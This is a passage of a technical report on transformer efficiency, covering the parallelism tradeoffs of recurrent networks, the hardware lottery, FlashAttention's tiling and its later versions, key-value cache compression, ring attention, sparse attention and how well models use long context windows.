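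Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that some linear recurrent networks can solve the swapping task and still run in parallel almost as easily as a transformer. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve harder problems, but they probably need a circuit depth that grows with the square of the logarithm of the text's length. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, that depth is about 256 to 400 instead of 16 to 20.

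They also trained small models to decide whether a chain of links connects two points in a graph. All the models learned the task for graphs of up to 100 points. On graphs of up to 300 points, only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed near perfect, while the transformer and the linear networks got much worse. When the task was to multiply long series of small matrices, the transformer did poorly and two of the linear networks did well. The tradeoff therefore affects what models learn in practice, at least on artificial tasks.

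A language model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own output. If the model writes down the positions of the five objects after each swap, each new line takes only one easy step from the line before, so a list of 1,000 swaps becomes 1,000 easy predictions. The more tokens the model writes, the more steps it can carry out in sequence, which is one reason a long chain of thought can help it reason. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers with small design additions can efficiently imitate a standard model of an ordinary computer this way. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

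Because of this, the transformer's parallelism limits it less than the theorem suggests. When the worked steps are already in the training text, the model can learn from all of them at once. It has to go through them in order only when it writes an answer, and the operator pays for the computation of each token. Reinforcement learning loses part of this benefit, since the model must first write the text it learns from.

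### The hardware lottery

The transformer suited chips that already existed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software "and not because the idea is superior". Her main example is neural networks, which researchers were slow to take seriously because ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications. She also describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. She asks how many other good ideas look like failures for the same reason.

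*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends Hooker's argument to the transformer, which her essay does not discuss, and warns that chips designed for transformers could lock in an architecture that is merely convenient. History gives the argument some support, since Vaswani and colleagues chose their attention formula partly because GPUs could compute it quickly. ParaRNN also fits the argument, because a better program made an old idea competitive on the same kind of hardware that had seemed to rule it out.

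Although not written as a reply, the work of Merrill and colleagues on recurrent networks gives a reason to think that parallel architectures did not beat serial ones by luck. The mathematics of a nonlinear recurrent network makes each step depend on the one before it, whatever chip it runs on. Newton's method does not remove this constraint. Where it works well, its running time still grows with the square of the logarithm of the length, as their theory predicts for nonlinear networks. Different hardware could make each step faster, but any machine that gets its power from parallel work will be better suited to computations that it can divide.

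The reply does not explain why the transformer beat other parallel designs. By the same theory, linear recurrent networks are nearly as parallel as the transformer, yet they reached large scale years later, after programmers had spent a long time optimizing attention. Hooker admits that it is hard to test whether an idea would have won on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also shape the hardware by writing algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which creates a market for those chips. But by Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, which few research groups can afford.

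Mishra and colleagues give three reasons for attention's success: it runs in parallel, programmers have written very efficient code for it, and it is good at finding information in the context. The second reason fits Hooker's argument best, because programmers might have put the same effort into another design. Attention's ability to look up any earlier token would be an advantage on any chip.

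## FlashAttention: the same attention with less memory traffic

A transformer can look up any earlier token because attention compares every pair of tokens. Before 2022, the usual implementation of attention stored the result of every comparison in a table. For long texts, the table did not fit in the GPU's memory, and even for short ones, the GPU spent much of its time moving the table in and out of memory. FlashAttention computes the same output without storing the whole table.

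### The size of the score matrix

A transformer layer runs attention several times in parallel. Each run, called a head, uses different queries, keys and values. For a text of N tokens, one head produces an N × N matrix of scores, S. Softmax turns these scores into weights, which form a second N × N matrix, P. Multiplying P by the values gives the head's output.

At 16,384 tokens, S has about 268 million entries and takes up 0.54 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. A layer with 16 heads needs 8.6 gigabytes for its 16 matrices. The GPU that Dao and colleagues used for their benchmarks had 40 gigabytes of memory. In training, the standard program also keeps P from every layer for the backward pass, so five layers would need 43 gigabytes for P alone. One head's queries, with 64 numbers per token, take up only 2 megabytes. Short texts avoid this problem because at 1,024 tokens the matrices for all 16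 heads fit in 34 megabytes.

The standard program also moves these matrices several times. One kernel computes S and writes it to high-bandwidth memory, a second reads S and writes P, and a third reads P and multiplies it by the values. Softmax is memory-bound, so the arithmetic units mostly wait for data.

### Attention in blocks

FlashAttention divides the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for on-chip memory, a technique called tiling. A single kernel loads a block of keys and values, then goes through the blocks of queries one at a time. For each pair of blocks, it computes the scores on the chip, uses them to update the output, and discards them. A block of keys contains M / 4d tokens, where M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory and d is how many numbers represent each token in an attention head. For M = 50,000 and d = 64, that is about 195 tokens.

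Softmax makes this difficult because every weight depends on the whole row. The weight for a score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the scores in the row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score first, because in 32-bit numbers e^s overflows to infinity once s reaches 89. The largest score may be in the last block, so a program can't be sure of it until it has processed every block.

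The solution is a running softmax. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of e^(s−m) over the scores so far (ℓ), and the sum of e^(s−m) × v, where v is the value that belongs to each score (u). It computes the same three quantities for the next block, here marked b, and merges them:

m_new = max(m, m_b)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + e^(m_b − m_new) × ℓ_b

u_new = e^(m − m_new) × u + e^(m_b − m_new) × u_b

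The exponential factors convert both sums to the new maximum, so the kernel never has to return to earlier scores. After the last block, the output is u / ℓ. (The 2022 program divided by ℓ after every block and undid the division at the next one, which gives the same result.)

Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 2 in the first block and 4 and 1 in the second, and the corresponding values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40.

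| | m | ℓ | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 2 | 1.368 | 23.68 |
| Second block | 4 | 1.050 | 31.99 |
| Merged | 4 | 1.235 | 35.20 |

To merge the blocks, the kernel multiplies the first block's sums by e^(2−4), or 0.135, and adds the second block's sums. The output is 35.20 / 1.235 = 28.50, exactly the same as an ordinary softmax over all four scores gives.

Tiling and the running softmax both predate FlashAttention. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* credits the running softmax to Milakov and Gimelshein, who published it in 2018. Dao and colleagues combined the two techniques in one kernel that keeps the scores on the chip throughout.

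### Recomputing the scores during training

The backward pass needs P again. FlashAttention saves only the output and the final m and ℓ for each query. It recomputes the scores block by block from the queries and keys, and calculates each entry of P as e^(s−m) / ℓ. At 16,384 tokens, m and ℓ for 16 heads take up about 2 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for P.

Programmers had long used recomputation to save memory, even though it made programs slower. In FlashAttention it also saves time, because recomputing the scores on the chip is faster than reading P from high-bandwidth memory.

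One step of the backward pass adds up N products for every query, one for each entry in a row of P. Dao and colleagues show that this sum equals the dot product of two lists of d numbers, the head's output for that token and the gradient of that output, so the kernel doesn't need the whole row at once. They also reduce the memory needed for dropout, which sets random entries of P to zero during training. The kernel saves the state of the random-number generator and produces the same zeros again, so it doesn't have to store an N × N record of them.

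### How much memory traffic remains

Dao and colleagues prove how the costs grow when M is between d and N × d. The table ignores constant factors.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | N²d | N²d |
| Reads and writes to high-bandwidth memory | Nd + N² | N²d² / M |
| Extra memory | N² | N |

The middle row follows from the block size. The keys and values contain about N × d numbers and the chip holds M at a time, so the kernel needs about Nd / M rounds to process them. In each round it reads all the queries, another N × d numbers, so it reads about N²d² / M numbers in total.

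For long texts, FlashAttention therefore cuts traffic by a factor of about M / d². With 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which holds 50,000 16-bit numbers, and a head with d = 64, the predicted factor is about 12. The measured factor was eight. Dao and colleagues prove that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory. When M is as large as N × d, FlashAttention's traffic is on the order of N × d, and any method needs at least that much to read its inputs once.

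The factor M / d² does not depend on the length of the text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that traffic and arithmetic both remain quadratic, and that only the constant for traffic is far smaller. FlashAttention therefore speeds up attention by a constant factor, which allows only modestly longer texts when time is the limit. It helps much more when memory is the limit, because doubling the text now doubles the extra memory instead of quadrupling it.

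Exact attention probably can't avoid the quadratic arithmetic. According to ICLR Blogposts, Keles and others proved that computing attention takes nearly quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true.

### Speed and longer contexts

Dao and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass of attention on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, with 16 heads.

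| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOPs) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Memory traffic (gigabytes) | 35.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 35.1 | 11.7 |

The extra arithmetic comes from the recomputation. At 1.5 terabytes a second, moving the standard program's 35.3 gigabytes takes about 24 milliseconds, two thirds of its running time. Moving FlashAttention's 4.4 gigabytes takes 3 milliseconds, a quarter of its running time. Memory traffic no longer took up most of the running time, and increasing the block size beyond 256 tokens reduced traffic further without making FlashAttention faster.

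FlashAttention speeds up a whole model less than it speeds up attention alone, especially on short texts. Training BERT-large, a language model from 2018, to a set accuracy on 512-token texts took 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention, compared with 20.0 minutes for NVIDIA's record-setting program. The speedup was larger for the small version of GPT-2, measured against Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's optimized training software.

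| Program | Context (tokens) | Perplexity | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,000 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| FlashAttention | 1,000 | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| FlashAttention | 2,000 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| FlashAttention | 4,000 | 17.2 | 3.6 |

With the same context length, FlashAttention produced an equally good model in less time. Dao and colleagues then used part of the time saved to train with a context four times as long. Training was still 30 percent faster than the baseline, and the longer context improved perplexity by 0.7 according to the abstract, or by 1.0 according to the table.

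Longer contexts also brought worthwhile improvements in classifying long documents, a task the model could already do. On hospital discharge summaries, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 52.8 with 512 tokens to 57.1 with 16,384, although it dipped to 50.7 with 1,024. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

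### Path-X and the claim of new capabilities

The claim of "entirely new capabilities" rests on Path-X, which tests whether a path connects two points in an image, and on a larger version of it. Each Path-X image has 128 × 128 pixels, or 16,384 tokens. In earlier tests, every transformer had either run out of memory or done no better than random guessing, which gets 50 percent right. Dao and colleagues' transformer got 61.4 percent right. A model would get about the same score if it classified 23 percent of the images correctly and guessed at random on the rest.

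They write that this came "solely from using a longer sequence length", but they had first trained the model on Path-64, a version with smaller images, and then stretched its position information to fit the larger ones. Memory can't have been the only obstacle either, since some of the earlier transformers fit in memory and still scored no better than chance. On Pathfinder, the same task with 1,024-pixel images, the transformer scored 72.7 percent with or without FlashAttention, as expected of a kernel that leaves the results unchanged.

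Later work raised the score much further without a faster kernel. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) argued that researchers had underestimated transformers on such tests by training them badly. They used larger models with rotary position encoding, a now common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle based on the token's position. They also tried self-pretraining, in which the model learns to fill in hidden pixels in the training images before it learns the task. This requires no additional data.

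| Model | Path-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer with FlashAttention, pretrained on Path-64 | 61.4% |
| Transformer with rotary positions, trained from scratch | 84.7% |
| Transformer with rotary positions, self-pretrained | 93.0% |
| S4, trained from scratch | 96.4% |
| S4, self-pretrained | 96.9% |

S4, a recurrent network with linear updates and no attention, is older than FlashAttention and does better than any of the transformers. Solving Path-X was therefore new only for transformers.

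Amos and colleagues used FlashAttention but lacked the computing power for full attention at this length, so they divided the 16,384 pixels into blocks of 4,096 and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. Their high scores therefore don't depend on comparing every pair of pixels, the computation that FlashAttention made practical.

The larger version, Path-256, has 65,536 pixels. Dao and colleagues reached 63.1 percent on it with an approximate variant of their kernel that skips most blocks of the score matrix in a fixed pattern. They note that its paths are relatively shorter than those in Path-X, which makes a high score easier. Amos and colleagues reached 87.1 percent with a self-pretrained S4 but listed their transformers as computationally infeasible at this length. Although the memory problem had been solved by then, the amount of arithmetic in attention still grew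 with the square of the sequence length.

FlashAttention made it practical to train a transformer with exact attention on 16,384 tokens using a 40-gigabyte GPU. The accuracy of 61.4 percent was hardly useful, so in this report's terms the run crossed a feasibility threshold but did not yet give transformers a new capability. The rise to 93 percent came from better training and model design. Researchers could try those methods at this length only because training had come to need fewer computing resources, and much of that reduction came from block-local attention.

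### Saving memory without the speed

Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory*, described an earlier exact method that saved memory without the speedup. Like FlashAttention, it works through attention in blocks, keeps a running maximum and recomputes scores in the backward pass. They tested it with one attention head on one Google TPU.

At 16,384 tokens, the new method reduced the extra memory from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes for inference and from 2 gigabytes to 64 megabytes for training, but it was 13 percent slower than standard attention for inference and 35 percent slower for training. With a million tokens, standard attention ran out of memory. The new method needed only 256 megabytes of extra memory but took 45 seconds. At that speed, a model with 12 layers of 16 heads would spend about 2.4 hours on attention for a single forward pass.

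Dao and colleagues explain that Rabe and Staats minimized the total memory in use, whereas FlashAttention minimizes memory reads and writes, which determine most of the running time on a GPU. By default, Rabe and Staats processed 1,024 queries and 4,096 keys at a time. In 32-bit numbers, the scores for one such block take up 17 megabytes, far more than the 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory in each of an A100's processing units, so the scores would still have to travel through high-bandwidth memory. Rabe and Staats's method also stores a separate summary of each block of keys and merges the summaries at the end, while FlashAttention updates a single output as it goes.

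Rabe and Staats suggest that the hardware was also a factor, because standard attention already balances arithmetic and memory traffic on a TPU, which leaves less to gain. Either way, exact attention over long texts fit in memory about five months before FlashAttention appeared. FlashAttention added the speed that made long training runs practical.

### Later versions, 2023–2026

The first FlashAttention used only 30 to 50 percent of an A100's rated arithmetic speed, according to ICLR Blogposts. It assigned each head of each text to one processing unit, so with a single long text and 32 heads, 76 of the GPU's 108 units were idle. FlashAttention-2, released in July 2023, also divides the queries among the units, so a text of 8,192 tokens provides 64 pieces of work per head. It postpones the division by ℓ until the end and skips blocks in which every key comes after every query, since a language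 model doesn't use those scores. It ran about twice as fast as the first version.

On the newer H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35 percent of the chip's rated speed. The H100 can do 989 trillion FLOPs a second in matrix multiplications but only 3.9 trillion exponentials and similar functions. According to *FlashAttention-3*, a blog post introducing the 2024 version, the exponentials in softmax can therefore take half as long as the matrix multiplications, even though there are 512 times fewer of them. FlashAttention-3 alternates between two blocks, running one block's softmax during the other's matrix multiplications. This raised the speed from about 570 to 620 trillion FLOPs a second, and further changes raised it to 740.

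The next generation of chips made the imbalance worse. NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but each of its processing units still computes only 16 exponentials per clock cycle. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, so *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the kernel.

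FlashAttention-4 computes 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The polynomial's error is much smaller than the error from rounding to 16 bits. The kernel also rescales its running sums to a new maximum only when the old one is too low by a factor of more than 256, and the final division corrects for the rescalings it skips. In the backward pass, the main limit was traffic to on-chip memory, so groups of threads work in pairs and share the data they load. FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library, but Zadouri and colleagues report that NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques and caught up.

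*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that, in some cases, subtracts a constant chosen in advance instead of the running maximum, so it doesn't have to rescale its sums. Over 24 test cases it was 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, although it was 1.5 percent slower at the forward pass of causal attention, the kind most language models use. It was also less precise, with a largest relative error of 1.5 percent in the query gradients, about six times that of FlashAttention-4. Scores outside the permitted range can produce invalid numbers.

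The table gives approximate peak speeds for the forward pass with 16-bit numbers, in trillions of FLOPs a second.

| Kernel | GPU | Rated speed | Speed reached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | A100 | 312 | 40 | 13% |
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 312 | 125 | 40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (July 2023) | A100 | 312 | 225 | 72% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% |
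| FlashAttention-4 (March 2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |
| Stashuk and colleagues (September 2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,787 | 79% |

Attention ran about 14 times faster with the kernel by Stashuk and colleagues than with the first FlashAttention. Faster chips account for roughly a factor of seven, and better use of them for a factor of two. Without new kernels, much of the chips' added speed would have gone unused, as it did when FlashAttention-2 first ran on the H100.

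Little room remains for further gains of this kind. In one profiled run of the newest kernel, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all idle time would make the kernel only 3.7 percent faster. A chip running below its rated clock speed can be this busy and still fall short of its rated FLOPs. Chip designers have also removed one obstacle, the slow computation of exponentials. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes attention kernels for training, reports that the B300 computes them twice as fast as the B200. FLAMIA's kernels and those in *MpFA* (2026) are designed to run faster by using numbers with as few as four bits.

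## Long context windows: what faster attention did and what else was needed

In 2020, GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. By 2026, the largest windows from OpenAI and Anthropic held a million tokens, according to Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...*. The blog post *FlashAttention-3* says that FlashAttention "contributed to a massive increase" in context length, from 2,000–4,000 tokens in GPT-3 and Meta's OPT to 128,000 in GPT-4 and a million in Llama 3.

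FlashAttention contributed to longer context windows by removing the largest single demand for memory, the score matrix. A window of a million tokens also required a much smaller key-value cache, ways to divide one text among many GPUs, position encodings that work at unfamiliar distances, and training on long documents. Eventually, developers also stopped comparing every pair of tokens.

### The score matrix and the arithmetic

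three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) estimates that a model reading a million tokens in 2022 would have needed more than 130 terabytes of GPU memory on top of its weights, or about 1,700 H100s. Nearly all of this is for the attention score matrix, which takes up 128 terabytes for one layer with 64 heads and two bytes per number. FlashAttention never stores this matrix. Earlier methods such as Linformer, Performer and Reformer tried to avoid it by approximating attention. ICLR Blogposts explains that large language models rarely used them because they lost accuracy and were poorly suited to the hardware.

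FlashAttention left the amount of arithmetic as it was. How much that matters depends on the length of the text and on the model's width, D, which is how many numbers represent each token. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × D² weights, a third of them in the matrices around attention and the rest in the feed-forward network. At 2 FLOPs per weight, they cost 24 × D² FLOPs per token. Comparing a token with N others takes 2 × N × D FLOPs for the scores and as many again for the weighted average of the values. The two costs are equal when

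4 × N × D = 24 × D², so N = 6 × D

GPT-3 had a width of 12,288, so attention would have required more arithmetic than the rest of the layer only beyond about 74,000 tokens. At the model's actual limit of 2,048 tokens, attention added less than 3 percent to the layer's arithmetic. The context window could therefore grow much longer before arithmetic became the main problem, provided that the attention scores did not fill the memory first.

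Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 8,192, which puts the crossover at about 49,000 tokens. At token 128,000, attention takes 2.6 times as much arithmetic as everything else in the layer, and at token 1,000,000 it takes 20 times as much. (Over a whole text the ratios are half as large, because the average token has only half the text before it.)

Lengthening the context window from 4,000 tokens to a million multiplies attention's arithmetic by 62,500. FlashAttention-2 ran attention about 5.6 times as fast as the standard program on the same GPU. When attention takes up most of the running time, that speedup allows a text only 2.4 times as long to be processed in the same time. FlashAttention is therefore a much better explanation for windows of tens of thousands of tokens than for windows of a million.

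### The key-value cache

FlashAttention does nothing to shrink the key-value cache. For each token of text, the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, Llama 3.1 70B stores one key and one value in each of the 8 key-value heads in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, so at two bytes per number the model stores 327,680 bytes per token. That comes to 42 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes at a million, which is more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights take up. Every further user with a text of a million tokens would need another 328 gigabytes, which makes it hard to serve many people at once.

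The figure for Llama 3.1 70B would be eight times as large if each of its 64 query heads had its own keys and values, as in the original transformer. Multi-query attention, proposed in 2019, keeps separate queries for each head but has all heads share one set of keys and values. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that this made long contexts practical but also made models worse, and that later designs won back most of the loss. One of these designs is grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares a set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B uses it with eight groups of eight heads.

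Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers, the latent, and caches the latent instead. Each head has its own matrices for rebuilding its keys and values from the latent, so the heads can still differ. A program can merge these matrices into the neighbouring ones, so it never has to write out the full keys. Owen (2026), in *DeepSeek MLA*, calculates that DeepSeek-V3 caches 70,272 bytes per token, with each of its 61 layers storing 512 numbers for the latent and 64 for the token's position.

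| Cache | Bytes per token | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B if all 64 heads had their own keys and values | 2,621,440 | 336 GB | 2.6 TB |
| Llama 3.1 70B as built, grouped-query | 327,680 | 42 GB | 328 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B if it used multi-query | 40,960 | 5.2 GB | 41 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, latent | 70,272 | 9.0 GB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.11 GB | 0.89 GB |

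The last row comes from DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a model that uses smaller entries, stores fewer of them per text, and has fewer layers with a cache of their own. Only 4 of its 40 layers store a cache that covers the whole text, and most of the others reuse those caches. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry, while the fourth keeps an entry for each token. Together they store 2.5 entries per token, each taking 356 bytes at about four bits per number. Every layer also keeps its own keys and values for the last 128 tokens, but this storage does not grow with the text.

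For a million tokens, FlashAttention cut the memory needed from about 130 terabytes to 2.6 terabytes, a factor of 50, by removing the score matrix. Smaller caches brought it down to 0.89 gigabytes, a further factor of 2,900, although this second figure compares two very different models.

### Dividing one text among many GPUs

A developer with enough GPUs can split a long text across them. In Ring Attention, which Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel proposed in 2023, each GPU computes the queries, keys and values for one stretch of the text. It compares its queries with the keys it holds, then passes those keys and values to the next GPU in a ring and receives another block of them from the GPU behind it. After a full circle, every query has been compared with every key. The GPUs merge the partial results with the same running softmax that FlashAttention uses, so the output is exact.

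Passing blocks between GPUs adds no time if the arithmetic on one block takes longer than the transfer of the next. With blocks of c tokens and d numbers per head, a round takes 4 × c² × d FLOPs and moves 4 × c × d bytes, which is c FLOPs per byte. An H100 running at its rated speed with a 50-gigabyte-per-second link would need blocks of about 20,000 tokens. Long texts meet this condition. For example, a million tokens split across 32 GPUs makes blocks of 31,250.

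Such methods are collectively called context parallelism. The version in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) works with a cache that is compressed by merging groups of neighbouring tokens, and a group may be split between two GPUs. Each GPU therefore sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next one. After compressing, every GPU collects the compressed entries from all the others.

More GPUs solve the memory problem for those who can pay for them, but the total arithmetic stays the same.

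### Positions and long documents

A model also has to handle distances between tokens that were rare or absent in training. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. With 128 numbers per head and the usual settings, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token and the slowest 0.0066 degrees. Over a training text of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 27 degrees. By token 131,072 it would have made more than two full turns, passing through angles that it never reached in training.

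A simple remedy is to divide all positions by 32, which fits 131,072 tokens into the range the model was trained on. But then the fastest pair turns less than 2 degrees from one token to the next, and the model has trouble telling neighbouring tokens apart. YaRN, a method from 2023, slows the slow pairs, leaves the fast ones unchanged and partly slows those in between. According to Byrnes, this gives a model trained mostly on short texts a good starting point, so it needs much less training on long ones.

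Long context windows still require some training on long texts. DeepSeek-V4 began training on texts of about 4,000 tokens and moved up to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. Its developers made a particular effort to collect long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached a million tokens of context only after 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens.

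Efficient attention helps indirectly here, by making more training on long texts affordable. Subquadratic, a startup that sells long-context models, trained one of them on roughly a trillion tokens of books, documents and code. In *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), the company says this training was the most effective way it found to improve retrieval from long texts, and that its efficient attention made the training possible.

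### Attention that skips most of the text

Exact attention probably requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so developers turned to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the text. This changes the function that the model computes, so the model may miss something that full attention would have picked up, and its quality has to be tested again. FlashAttention needs no such test because it gives the same results as standard attention.

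Older sparse attention methods used fixed patterns, while newer ones learn which text to attend to. DeepSeek's native sparse attention, from early 2025, lets each token attend to summaries of all earlier blocks of text, the full contents of the few blocks that seem most relevant, and the most recent tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, released in September 2025 with the company's V3.2-Exp model, selects individual tokens instead.

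*IndexCache* (2026) describes how a small component called the indexer scores all earlier tokens against the current one and picks the 2,048 with the highest scores. The main attention then reads only those, which at a million tokens is 0.2 percent of the text. Developers first briefly train only the indexer to imitate the weights that full attention gives to tokens, then switch on the selection and train the whole model with it. The indexer uses little compute per comparison because it has few heads and calculates with 8-bit numbers. But it still compares every token with all earlier ones, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length and becomes a significant share of the total in long texts.

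DeepSeek-V4, released as a preview in April 2026, compresses the text before searching it. In its larger version, about half of the layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and attend to a selected 1,024 of these entries. The others merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. At that length, the larger version needs 27 percent of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10 percent of its cache. DeepSeek (2026) announced it with "Welcome to the era of cost-effective 1M context length". In V4.1-Flash, most layers also reuse other layers' selections. A few layers still scan the whole text, but its arithmetic for writing one token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

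*Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) argues that a sparse method with a quadratic indexer gives only a constant-factor speedup. It proposes storing summaries of keys in a tree, with each higher level summarizing the one below. A query starts at the top and follows the most promising branches, so it doesn't have to score every token. Existing models could adopt this method after about a billion tokens of further training.

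*Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) takes a similar approach with clusters of keys and gives timings at 10 million tokens. One attention layer of the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27B processed input 72 times as fast as with full attention and generated output 43 times as fast. Compared with GLM-5.3-Flash, which already had sparse attention, the speedups were 23-fold and 4.6-fold. The speedup for a whole model would be smaller because attention is only part of its computation.

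Substitutes for standard attention that need less computation can also fail. Some developers have converted already trained models to linear attention, which keeps a state of fixed size. Gervais (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, compared these conversions with a cruder method that needs no training and lets the model see only the most recent tokens and the first few. The cruder method scored 2 to 10 times as high on two long-text tests.

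### Subquadratic's 12 million tokens

Subquadratic offers the longest context windows, and nearly all the figures about them come from the company itself. In June 2026 it presented SubQ 1.1 Small, which uses sparse attention whose computation, it says, grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The model found a single fact hidden in 12 million tokens 98 percent of the time, but retrieving one fact is the easiest kind of long-text task. On RULER, whose 13 tasks also include following chains of variables and counting frequent words, the company reported a score of 99.1 percent, but only for 128,000 tokens, about 1 percent of the advertised length. According to Subquadratic, the data company Appen independently verified the results.

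Subquadratic's next model, Savant, appeared on December 2, 2026 with a smaller window of 4 million tokens. Chief executive Alex Whedon told Dotson that customers should first get used to a window of that size. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a RULER score of 92.6 percent at the full 4 million tokens, filling the earlier gap. Savant takes 10.3 seconds to begin answering a prompt of a million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million. Four times the text takes about 4.4 times as long, which fits the claim of roughly linear growth. So far, these numbers come only from the company.

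The comparisons with other methods overstate both models' advantages. Savant's attention needs 575 times fewer FLOPs per layer than full attention at 4 million tokens, but a competing model would be unlikely to use full attention at that length. SubQ 1.1 Small ran 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, a kernel from 2023. If that test used an H100, the speedup over FlashAttention-3 would have been roughly half as large.

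### How much of the window a model can use

A model's advertised window is the length of text it accepts, but how much of that text it can use depends on the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task at lengths of up to 28,000 tokens. The model always retrieved a fact from a fixed position, and it picked out the most common words 90 percent of the time at 28,000 tokens. When it had to follow a variable through six assignments, its accuracy fell to about 30 percent by 16,000 tokens. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, so the last one could be off by about 16 points, but the differences between the tasks are much larger.

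Larger models show the same pattern at longer context lengths. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a Gemini 3 model answered every question that needed one piece of evidence, and cited the evidence correctly, in texts of up to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens). GPT-4.1 fell to 81 percent at that length. Questions that required combining two pieces of evidence were clearly harder, even for models that did very well with one. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in several ways. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the basic versions, but all of them did far worse as the tasks got harder.

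*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions that required chains of logical deductions. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy fell sharply after 10 steps for most of them, and several came close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Longer chains also came with longer texts, so the test does not fully separate the effect of text length from that of the number of steps. But the texts stayed well within the advertised context windows, which suggests that the number of steps was the main difficulty. These models now have successors, so the point at which accuracy drops has probably moved.

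DeepSeek tested the same V4 models at a million tokens with and without written reasoning before the answer. The tests included MRCR, which measures retrieval from a long context, and CorpusQA, which measures question answering over a large collection of documents.

| Model and setting | MRCR, 1 million tokens | CorpusQA, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| V4-Flash, high reasoning effort | 76.9 | 59.3 |
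| V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| V4-Pro, high reasoning effort | 83.3 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 92.9 | 71.7 |

Reasoning doubled one of V4-Flash's scores and nearly quadrupled the other, with the same context window and the same kind of attention. Efficient attention let the model take in a million tokens, but much of its ability to use them came from training it to reason and letting it generate the extra output.

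### Codebases, agents and the alternatives

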